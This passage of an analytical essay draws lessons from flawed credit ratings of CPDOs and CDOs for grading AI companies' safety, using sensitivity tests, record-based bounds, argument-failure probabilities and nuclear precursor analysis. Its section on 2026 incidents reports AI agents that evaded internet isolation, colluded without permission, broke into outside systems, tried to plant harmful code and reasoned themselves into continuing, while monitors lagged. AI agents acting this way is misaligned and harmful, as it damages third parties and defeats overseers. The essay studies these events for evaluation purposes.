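Moody's CPDO model also contained a coding error, which a Moody's analyst found in January 2007 while investigating why the model's results differed from those of an investment bank's model for the same deal. According to the SEC (2010), the error had raised the results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches (steps on the rating scale) for notes from eleven issuers, worth just under $1 billion. Moody's corrected the code in February but left the existing ratings unchanged for almost a year.

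The Financial Times revealed the error in May 2008 and put its effect at up to four notches, in a report quoted by Tanta (2008) in *Which Ratings Model is Broken?*. According to Gordy and Willemann, the newspaper also alleged that when Moody's corrected the error, it made two other changes to its method that offset the correction, including a cap on the volatility of spreads, and that new CPDOs still came out as Aaa. Moody's reportedly considered a third change but dropped it because, in the words of a leaked document, it "did not help the rating".

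Gordy and Willemann found that the mistake was not the main cause of the failed ratings. They couldn't identify the second change, so they tried the most likely possibilities. They removed the volatility caps, raised the correlation between grades to 60 per cent, and cut the speed at which spreads returned to average to a fifth. Even with all three adjustments, the simulated AA, A and BBB spreads never all reached their November 2007 levels at the same time. S&P's ratings also failed, and nobody has reported that a coding error played a significant part in them.

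An evaluator can vary every input to a model and still miss the real danger. No plausible inputs to Moody's model produced the spreads of 2007, because it assumed that shocks followed a bell curve, and large shocks occurred far more often than that assumption implied.

### What outside checks found

Two rival agencies publicly doubted the CPDOs' AAA ratings in April 2007, before the crisis. DBRS, a Canadian agency, varied the data and the design of the model. Gordy and Willemann report that it accepted that reasonable assumptions could produce a AAA, but found that equally reasonable ones produced a BBB, eight notches lower. Fitch concluded that the first CPDOs didn't deserve even a AA.

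Risk.net's *Derivative Fitch criticises first-generation CPDOs* reports that Fitch found constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs) sensitive to very small changes in volatility, in the gain from renewing contracts and in trading costs. Fitch also objected that the ratings relied on only about four years of data from good times. Its analyst Stefan Bund said the notes "wouldn't survive" severe stress in the market for investment-grade debt. Fitch competed with S&P and Moody's and had a commercial reason to criticise their ratings, but it published its reasoning months before the first default, and that reasoning proved correct.

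Cont and Jessen later rebuilt the CPDO with a much simpler model. The agencies' models tracked the ratings and spreads of every company, which took hundreds of variables and data that few outsiders had. Cont and Jessen modelled only the total rate of default in the index and calculated the spread from that. With so few inputs, they could change one at a time and see how the results changed.

| Change to the standard case | Chance of default within ten years | Grade on S&P's scale |
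|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75% | AA- |
| Starting spread of 38 basis points instead of 47 | 3.27% | A- |
| Creditors recover 60% after a default instead of 40% | 2.87% | A- |
| Less aggressive leverage | 5.49% | BBB |
| More aggressive leverage | 0.47% | AAA |
| Interest rates of 10% instead of 5% | 0.06% | AAA |
| Interest rates of 1% instead of 5% | 32.2% | B+ |

(Cont and Jessen give the standard case an A+, but 1.75 per cent is a AA- on the thresholds they list.)

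Interest rates had the largest effect, and a rate of 1 per cent was plausible, since the US Federal Reserve had kept its main rate there as recently as 2004. The leverage rows show that a bank could also get a better rating by making losses rarer but more severe. More aggressive leverage improved the grade by making default rarer, but it raised the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases from 6.0 to 9.4 per cent of the money invested. In a simulated market with higher spreads, it raised that loss from 10.5 to 51.1 per cent, and the grade still improved to AAA.

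The number of simulations also affects the result. Cont and Jessen ran 10,000, so the 1.75 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about 0.26 percentage points. Two teams using identical models and inputs could therefore get different ratings, AA- and A+, by chance.

Outsiders can also rebuild a model on a different theory. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) did this for 279 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004, adding a hidden influence that affects all borrowers at once and changes over time. This would have reduced the amount of AAA debt by 12 per cent on average. Among CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets, the rating agencies later downgraded about 80 per cent of the AAA tranches that were high-risk under the new model, and none of those that were low-risk. The study had the advantage of hindsight, but it shows that an alternative model can identify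 which grades to worry about.

### Testing a grade for an AI company

These tests need no loss history, so an evaluator of AI companies can use them too. Suppose an evaluator grades how well a company prevents misuse of its models, based on the share of determined attackers who get dangerous help. A share below 1 per cent earns an A, 1 to 3 per cent a B, 3 to 10 per cent a C, 10 to 30 per cent a D, and anything higher an F.

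The company has a filter on requests, a checker on replies and a team that reviews suspicious accounts. The evaluator estimates that 10 per cent of attackers get past the filter, that 20 per cent of those also get past the checker, and that the reviewers fail to stop 40 per cent of those who get past both in time. Multiplying the three gives an estimate that 0.8 per cent of attackers get past all three safeguards, which earns the company an A.

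#### Varying the inputs

The evaluator now varies one input at a time across its plausible range, keeping the others at their best guesses. A colleague points out that attackers might avoid all three safeguards by using a stolen copy of the model, so the evaluator adds a row for that case.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Attackers who succeed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the filter | 10% | 5% to 30% | 0.4% to 2.4% | A to B |
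| Then get past the checker | 20% | 10% to 60% | 0.4% to 2.4% | A to B |
| Then escape the reviewers | 40% | 20% to 80% | 0.4% to 1.6% | A to B |
| Use a stolen copy instead | 0% | 0% to 5% | 0.8% to 5.8% | A to C |

Theft has the largest effect, although the original calculation omitted it. Leaving out a factor amounts to assuming it is zero, as S&P did when it ignored the cost of companies being downgraded while a CPDO was insuring them.

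Inputs can also be wrong together. If the evaluator tries the low, best and high values of the first three inputs in every combination and assumes no theft, 13 of the 27 combinations give an A, 9 a B, 4 a C and 1 a D. With 5 per cent theft, 25 give a C and 2 a D. These counts justify publishing "A to C, depending mainly on whether attackers can steal the model" instead of a plain A, though they aren't probabilities, because the combinations aren't equally likely.

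The evaluator should fix the ranges before seeing how they affect the grade. Otherwise, the evaluator can easily find a reason why one year of low spreads is plausible and two years are not. Ranges can come from variation in test results, disagreement among experts, or different methods of estimating the same thing. For example, the three estimates of yearly attempts behind the ransomware model already provide a range.

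The test also works for grades that come from a rubric instead of a risk model. A rubric's main assumption is its weights. The AI Safety Index weighted six domains equally and gave Anthropic 2.66, a C+. Doubling the weight of either Governance and Accountability or Information Sharing would raise the score to at least 2.70, which would be a B- if the Future of Life Institute rounds down, as it appears to. Doubling the weight of Existential Safety would lower the score to about 2.5, still a C+. The grade is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights, but this doesn't show whether the reviewers judged each domain correctly.

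Grades with wide ranges are still useful. If every company's range runs from A to D, readers should know that the evaluator doesn't have enough evidence to grade the companies. More often, the ranges show where to look for better evidence. In the example, the evaluator would learn more from spending a month on the company's security against theft than on more tests of the filter.

#### Working backwards from the top grade

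It is also useful to start from the result and ask what would have to be true for the A to be wrong. With the other inputs at their best guesses, the grade falls to a B if:

- more than 12.5 per cent of attackers get past the filter
- more than 25 per cent of those get past the checker
- more than 50 per cent of the remainder escape the reviewers
- more than about 1 in 500 attackers use a stolen copy

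People find it easier to judge statements like these than to defend an exact estimate. A security specialist may be unable to say how likely theft is but quite sure that nobody could rule out a 1 in 500 chance. The raters would then have to withdraw the A rating, whatever the tests of the filter showed.

The evaluator can also use the thresholds to work out how much testing the grade requires. If 20 out of 200 test attacks get past the filter, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, which is above the threshold. It would take about 550 attacks with the same success rate to bring that upper limit down to 12.5 per cent. This calculation assumes the test attacks are as good as real ones, which more tests of the same kind can't establish.

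An analyst could have done the equivalent exercise for CPDOs in a few minutes. The AAA rating was wrong if spreads started four basis points lower or stayed low for two years, and both conditions were already happening or easy to imagine.

#### Replaying bad conditions

Ranges based on recent experience will be too narrow if recent years were calm, so the evaluator should also run the calculation with known bad conditions. The data for these needn't come from the exact thing being graded. S&P could have tested its CPDO ratings with the 2002 spreads of the companies in the index, although neither CPDOs nor the index existed then.

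An AI evaluator can choose from past incidents, including some at the companies being rated. One of Anthropic's filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. In the example, an attacker who knows of such a gap gets past the filter every time, so 8 per cent of attackers succeed (100 × 20 × 40 per cent) and the grade falls to a C. If the attacker's wording also gets past the reply checker every time, 40 per cent succeed and the grade is an F. The evaluator can then ask how the company would discover the gap and how quickly.

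Other conditions could come from ordinary software companies' long experience with stolen passwords, dishonest employees and rushed releases. Duration matters as well as severity. The imitation of Surf survived the peak in March 2008 and recovered most of its value by May, but it failed when spreads rose again and stayed high. Similarly, a company whose reviewers can cope with a week of heavy attacks may not cope with three months of them.

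A replay tests only conditions that have already occurred, so passing one is a minimum standard. A company that would fail shouldn't get the top grade.

#### Having someone else rebuild the model

Moody's found its coding error because someone compared its results with those of a separate model. This was partly luck, because a client's question about a new deal prompted the comparison, and Moody's had already rated the notes of twelve issuers by then. An AI evaluator should arrange such a comparison before publishing. It shouldn't rely on the company it is rating to find mistakes, because the company has little reason to question one in its favour.

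The easiest test is to give a second team the evidence and the written method but not the original spreadsheet or code. If the second team gets a different grade, either someone made a mistake or the written method is unclear. The teams should compare results step by step, because two errors can cancel out in the total. They should also decide in advance how large a difference must be before they investigate it.

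A more demanding version of the test gives the second team only the evidence and the question. That team might build a model that includes theft from the start, or one that treats the three safeguards as failing together. Cont and Jessen's example suggests that the second model should be simpler than the original, so that people can see which assumptions most affect the result. If both models give an A, the evaluator can be more confident in it, provided the second team didn't borrow the first team's assumptions. S&P and ABN Amro agreed on the CPDO largely because they were using versions of the same model. Likewise, an evaluator who starts from a company's own risk model is likely to repeat its omissions.

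Outsiders can test how far a rating depends on its assumptions only if they know how it was produced. Gordy and Willemann point out that nobody outside the agencies could verify the CPDO simulations without the full method, the inputs and the list of insured companies, which the agencies had not disclosed. An AI evaluator may have to withhold some details, such as the exact attacks that got past a filter, because criminals could use them. It can still publish the formula, the range for each input and the grade thresholds, and let a second team see the rest in confidence.

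## Limiting the confidence a grade expresses

A grade can stay the same under every change to its inputs and still express more confidence than the evidence supports. An AI company may cite a record without catastrophes or a risk model that gives a tiny probability. Neither is enough to show that the risk is very low, and an evaluator can calculate roughly how far each falls short.

### What a clean record proves

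If a company has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe every year, its chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value left, the 95 per cent upper bound, is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

Six companies watched for five years provide 30 company-years. If none of them causes a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3/30, or about 10 per cent a year for each company. The same six companies would need 50 years without a catastrophe to support a claim of "below 1 per cent" from the record alone.

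This doesn't mean that the risk is 10 per cent. A clean record is good evidence against high risks but almost no evidence against low ones. Companies with a 10 per cent yearly risk would get through 30 company-years safely only 4 per cent of the time. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 they would do so 97 per cent of the time, and at 1 in a million almost always. A grader therefore can't use the record to tell the last two risks apart, although one is a thousand times the other.

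The calculation also treats the 30 company-years as independent trials under constant conditions. AI companies use similar methods and face the same attackers, so a flaw at one may exist at all of them. Their models keep changing, and a company's years of safe operation with a model that couldn't help design a virus are weak evidence that it can safely operate one that can.

| What the record contains | Independent company-years | Upper bound on yearly risk |
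|---|---|---|
| Six independent companies, five comparable years | 30 | 9.5% |
| The same companies, but only the last year is comparable | 6 | 39% |
| Six companies that would all fail together, five comparable years | 5 | 45% |

(The table uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too high when n is small.)

Stuart Russell has proposed limiting the risk of losing control of an AI system to one in a hundred million a year. Confirming that limit from track records alone would take about 300 million company-years without such a loss.

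### Why testing can't fill the gap

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

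Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six recorded stages of repair. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting. This works only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates.

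Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise warned, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that the most critical software often requires reliability at or beyond the state of the art. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showing that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case. He argues that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard, but he doesn't expect measurement to be practical in every case.

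AI companies can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can run a million test conversations in parallel. If none of the million fails, the upper bound is three failures per million conversations. But if customers hold 100 million conversations a day, that still allows 300 failures a day. The bound also applies only to conversations like those tested, and an attacker will look for a different kind.

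### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Evaluators who can't observe a low risk have to calculate it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result of such a calculation is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that matters to everyone else has to include the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

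X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that".

A risk model might put the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic at one in a million. The evaluator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model contains a serious flaw, and that the yearly risk would be 1 per cent if it did. The case where the model is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is therefore about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the model's figure. Refining the model until it gave one in a billion would barely change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

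#### How often arguments fail

A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Audits of working spreadsheets have found errors in about 88 per cent of them. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake could kill someone.

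Ord and colleagues sort flaws into three kinds:

- A calculation can contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- A model can leave something out. The designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored reactions involving one form of lithium.
- The underlying theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

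The CPDO raters made errors of the first two kinds. Moody's made a coding mistake, and both agencies assumed that credit spreads would move gently. For AI, a theory error might be believing that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

Even careful physicists miss flaws in their arguments. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, a safety analysis put the chance that it would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

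The argument was flawed because it relied partly on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth or the Moon, and nobody would be alive to notice if they had. Max Tegmark, who now chairs the Future of Life Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the flaw did no harm. The same flaw would affect any AI safety record offered as evidence that human extinction is unlikely.

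#### The objection that the last two numbers are guesses

Nobody can measure the chance that a new risk model is flawed, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues admit this but argue that rough figures are enough to change how people should read a tiny probability. Different guesses, combined with the same model estimate of one in a million, give these results:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Yearly risk if it is | Total yearly risk |
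|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |

The totals differ by a factor of 5,000, so the formula can't give a reliable estimate. But every total is at least twice the model's figure. An evaluator who rejects all these guesses and publishes one in a million is also guessing, because that figure assumes the argument has no chance of being wrong.

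*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more generally that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough expert estimates. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* did so, and they had no large trials to draw on either.

Doubt about an argument could in principle lower an estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance that any given argument is wrong is far greater than that.

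A more serious worry is that the formula could make everything look dangerous, since any safety argument might be wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, so it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. Frontier AI is different because experts have described in detail how it could cause mass deaths. Still, an evaluator who applies the same two guesses to every company learns nothing about which is better prepared, so the formula is better for limiting the confidence of a claim than for ranking companies.

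The most cautious version assumes that a flawed argument means certain disaster. An evaluator would then have to be 99.9999 per cent sure of the argument to claim a risk of one in a million. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treat doubt about a safety claim as part of the claim, because experts can rarely be certain that such a claim is true.

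Adding a second, independent argument reduces the problem much more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the epidemic example falls to about two in a million. If the arguments share a tenth of their flaws, the total is about 1 in 85,000. Physicists used this approach to assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate and, in case that was wrong, also showed that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. For an AI company, one argument might rest on what its model can't do and another on who can access it, as long as the two don't depend on the same tests.

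### Capping the grade

Evaluators can turn these limits into a rule by capping the grade. They score the company as usual but publish no grade above a set level until they have a particular kind of evidence. Credit rating agencies have sometimes withheld their top grades from securities backed by new kinds of loans, regardless of their models' results. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a major hurricane strikes, also rarely receive high ratings. Their risk estimates come largely from simulated disasters, and a single real disaster can wipe out the investment.

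A cap based on model error would have prevented the Aaa rating that Moody's gave the CPDO UBS arranged in 2007. The rating implied less than a 1 in 250,000 chance of default within a year. If Moody's model had a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the rating could be right only if the chance of default was below 1 in 2,500 even with a flawed model. BBB- bonds default at a rate of about 1 in 130 a year, and nobody could have known that a type of security invented the year before was so much safer than that.

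For AI companies, the cap could depend on what the evaluator has checked. An evaluator might cap the grade at C if it has seen only public documents, and at B until a second team has repeated the most important tests. An A might also require the company to have passed unannounced drills. The levels are a matter of judgement, but companies would know in advance what evidence could raise their grade.

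Caps have several weaknesses:

- They hide differences. If three companies reach a cap of C, readers can't tell which is best, and none of them gains a better grade by improving. The evaluator can publish the uncapped score as well, with the reason for the cap.
- Raters can get round a rule about short histories by borrowing a longer one. The agencies that rated CDOs would have pointed to decades of corporate defaults. The rule has to require a record of the same kind of product, including at least one bad period.
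- A company can take its business to an evaluator without a cap, so caps work best when the company doesn't choose its evaluator.
- The cap itself may be too high. An A would still have been far too generous for the junior AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs, at least half of which lost everything.

The last weakness is the most serious for AI, because a reader may assume that a capped grade already accounts for every doubt. A cap can stop an evaluator from claiming too much, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is.

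### What nuclear regulators learn from near misses

In a near miss, some of the steps towards a catastrophe happen but the harm does not. In a record that counts only catastrophes, a year with a near miss looks the same as a quiet year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns more from such events through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. An expert committee had recommended this kind of analysis the year before.

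NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Nuclear plants must report certain failures, and reviewers discard about 85 per cent of the reports as unlikely to matter. For the rest, an analyst may need to use a risk model of the plant concerned. In the model, the analyst marks whatever failed as failed, leaves everything else at its normal chance of failure, and recalculates the chance of damage to the reactor core.

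If a plant has three independent barriers, each of which fails once in 100 times when needed, the chance that all three fail in an emergency is one in a million. If two fail and the third holds, nobody is hurt, but the event scores 1 in 100 because only one barrier was left.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, though the threshold is higher for some reactor shutdowns. An event that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a significant precursor. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators. An operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The event scored 1 in 100. In 2002 the same plant had damage to the lid of its reactor vessel and faults in its emergency cooling, which together scored 6 in 1,000. This event is the most recent significant precursor on the NRC's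 2024 list.

The number of precursors alone can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began, but two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the combined risk. Unlike a count of reactor accidents, the record shows both this concentration of risk and where plants are weak. Failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three of those years, matching the highest number for any three-year period.

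An AI evaluator could in principle do the same calculation. Suppose the 30 clean company-years contained five near misses that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and a sixth that had a 1 in 100 chance. These add up to 0.015 expected catastrophes, or about 1 in 2,000 per company-year, which is far more informative than an upper bound of 10 per cent. But the estimate depends on companies reporting every near miss and on a model that correctly estimates how close each one came to catastrophe. The NRC can rely on a legal duty to report and a model of each plant, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable model of how a catastrophe would unfold.

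### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had acted against outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. All three had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

| Reported by | What happened | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet, worked together without permission and broke into outside systems | They compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research systems, and obtained a limited amount of private data |
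| Anthropic | Test systems that should have been offline were connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude models attacked real organisations | Four incidents of unauthorised access; in the most serious of the first three, the model reached several hundred rows of company data |
| AISI | Agents with permitted internet access took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip harmful code into a public software project | AISI found no real-world harm, and a volunteer reviewer refused the code |

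OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot", but the company had also missed a series of warnings during it. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. The security alert that led to the full investigation came on 19 July.

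An evaluator can treat these events as the NRC treats a precursor, by asking which barriers failed and which held. The models' own restraint failed in most cases, although one of Anthropic's models stopped when it identified its target as real. Isolation from the internet failed at OpenAI and Anthropic, while AISI had chosen to allow access. Monitoring was late in all three. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. AISI's *Incident Report* concludes that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success. An evaluator who had expected monitors to catch a misbehaving agent in time should now consider that less likely, at least during internal tests.

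#### Why they are not a loss history

None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and nobody knows how likely any of them was to become one. The NRC could give Davis-Besse a score of 6 in 1,000 because engineers know what else must fail before a core melts, but there is no agreed list of the steps between an AI agent breaking into a company and an AI agent causing mass deaths.

The incidents don't yield a usable rate either. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 per cent. Anthropic initially found them in 6 of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000 because the organisations used different tasks, models and settings. Neither rate applies to ordinary customers, whose models have more safeguards and are seldom told to attack anything. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

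The cases aren't independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved tests built by the same outside partner, and most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single model. The models are also changing. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models' outputs described the test as a simulation, which it was, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

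Finally, the number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, and the fourth incident, from January, wasn't discovered until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. If a company has reported no incidents, it may have had none or may never have searched for them.

#### What they should change

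The incidents are most useful to an evaluator as evidence of how likely a safety argument is to be flawed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 incidents don't refute that, since they mostly involved later models and caused no catastrophe. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

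Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude had seemed to believe it was in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way that let them continue, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. An evaluator who accepted the first explanation would have been wrong within about two months. That is a good reason to put the chance of a flaw in such arguments well above 1 per cent.

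Lowering a company's grade for every incident it discloses would punish it for searching and reward companies that don't. The NRC avoids this problem because it requires reporting. Until AI companies must also report incidents, an evaluator should ask each one how many records it searched, what the search could have missed and how long staff took to act on the first warning. On the last question, OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June should count against it more than its decision to publish the details.

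## Controlling departures from the model or standard

Evaluators override a grade when they use judgement to move it away from what the rubric or model produced. For example, they might mark a company down for mishandling an alert when the rubric doesn't cover that evidence. Overrides are sometimes right, because no rubric covers everything. But most overrides of collateralized debt obligation (CDO) ratings made the rating more generous, and the CDOs with the largest overrides later did worse. AI companies can also get a more generous result by weakening the promises that evaluators hold them to, and four have weakened their pledges to pause.

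### How far S&P went beyond its model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the output of the rating agency's own model. The paper does not name the agency, but Griffin's later work identifies it as S&P.

The model's main output was a level of loss high enough that the chance of exceeding it was within the agency's limit for a AAA rating. If that level was 30 per cent of the pool, at most 70 per cent of the CDO could be AAA. Griffin and Tang measured the override as the share that S&P rated AAA minus the share that its model allowed. If S&P rated 80 per cent of this CDO AAA, the override was 10 percentage points.

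On average, 63.4 per cent of a CDO qualified for a AAA under the model, but S&P gave a AAA to 75.5 per cent. This average override of 12.1 percentage points made the AAA portion about 19 per cent larger than it would have been under the model. The override was upward in 84 per cent of cases.

S&P departed furthest from the model where the model was strictest. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model allowed an AAA share of 42.6 per cent and S&P added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest, S&P added almost nothing. Very different pools ended up with fairly similar AAA shares. Bankers may have had an AAA share in mind and analysts found a way to approve it, or the model may have been too strict on some pools and the analysts corrected it.

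The CDOs' later performance supports the less flattering explanation. CDOs with larger overrides had suffered worse downgrades by July 2009, even after Griffin and Tang controlled for asset type and year of issue. Each extra 10 points of override raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 21 to 38 per cent, depending on the other controls.

Overrides were not the main reason that the mortgage CDOs collapsed, however, because S&P overrode its model least for the type that failed worst.

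| What the CDO held | AAA share the model allowed | AAA share S&P gave | Override, in points | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mortgage securities | 71.7% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 56.8% | 71.5% | 14.7 | 63.0% |
| Company loans | 56.6% | 72.6% | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Bonds | 62.4% | 72.8% | 10.4 | 24.0% |

Recording overrides can't correct a bad model. An agency that had followed its model exactly would still have given AAA ratings to most of the debt in the mortgage CDOs.

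Griffin and Tang also tested the reasons that agencies give for departing from their models, including an experienced manager, insurance on the senior tranche and a reserve line of credit. Together these three explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in overrides, and CDOs with insurance or a more experienced manager were more likely to be downgraded. S&P analysed cash flows separately from the main model, so strong cash flows might have justified a larger AAA tranche, but among the 408 CDOs with cash flow data, those with more spare cash flow had smaller overrides. Griffin and Tang can't rule out some other good reason for the overrides, but if there was one, it didn't make the ratings more accurate.

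#### A standard that S&P rarely met

S&P also departed from its published standard, which set the highest chance of default it would accept for each grade. Only 1.4 per cent of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met the AAA standard. Almost all the others met only the AA standard. From about April 2007, most new CDOs complied, but S&P went on monitoring the older ones against the looser limits. It was therefore using two standards for the same grade, and Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change.

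The looser standard enlarged the average AAA tranche by 2.7 points, much less than the overrides did. Without either departure, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB. The draft estimates that the difference was worth $86 billion to the issuers of the 916 CDOs.

The 12.1, 84 and 1.4 per cent figures come from the 2009 draft, which elsewhere gives the last as 1.3 per cent. The abstract of the journal version, Griffin and Tang (2012), omits these figures but confirms the main findings, reporting that 91.2 per cent of AAA CDOs before April 2007 met only the AA standard and that AAA tranches had BBB levels of protection on average.

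### Matching a rival's grade

Rating catering would explain some of these overrides. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, collected S&P's and Moody's assumptions for 716 CDOs that both agencies had rated. For the same CDO, the agencies' estimates of the assets' default probability differed by an average of 30 per cent, and their estimates of default correlation by 57 per cent. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through S&P's model, the share of a CDO rated AAA differed by an average of 6 percentage points.

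Yet the two agencies nearly always agreed on the grade. In a larger sample of 2,790 CDOs, both agencies gave a AAA to 96.3 per cent, by value, of the tranches that both had rated and at least one had rated AAA.

Agreement between two agencies' ratings proves little on its own. If S&P's model allowed a 70 per cent AAA tranche and Moody's allowed 80 per cent, a bank could issue a 70 per cent tranche and both agencies could honestly rate it AAA. The overrides are more revealing, because each agency went further beyond its own model when its rival's model was more lenient. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more than S&P's, S&P's override was about 7 points larger than when the models agreed. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's override was about 3.5 points larger.

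This could happen without the agencies talking to each other, because a banker could tell one agency's analysts what the other was likely to accept. Eric Kolchinsky, who managed a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

#### Why shopping is not enough

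If banks shopped among honest agencies, a CDO with two AAA ratings should have been safer than a CDO with one. Suppose half of all CDOs are sound, and each of two agencies independently gives a AAA to 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. Then 90 per cent of the CDOs with a AAA from both agencies would be sound, compared with 30 per cent of those that only one agency would rate AAA.

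Investors seem to have reasoned this way. They accepted 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points less interest a year when both agencies had rated a CDO. On an average AAA portion of $547 million, a reduction of 0.04 points saves the issuer about $1.5 million over seven years, roughly three times the typical fee for a rating.

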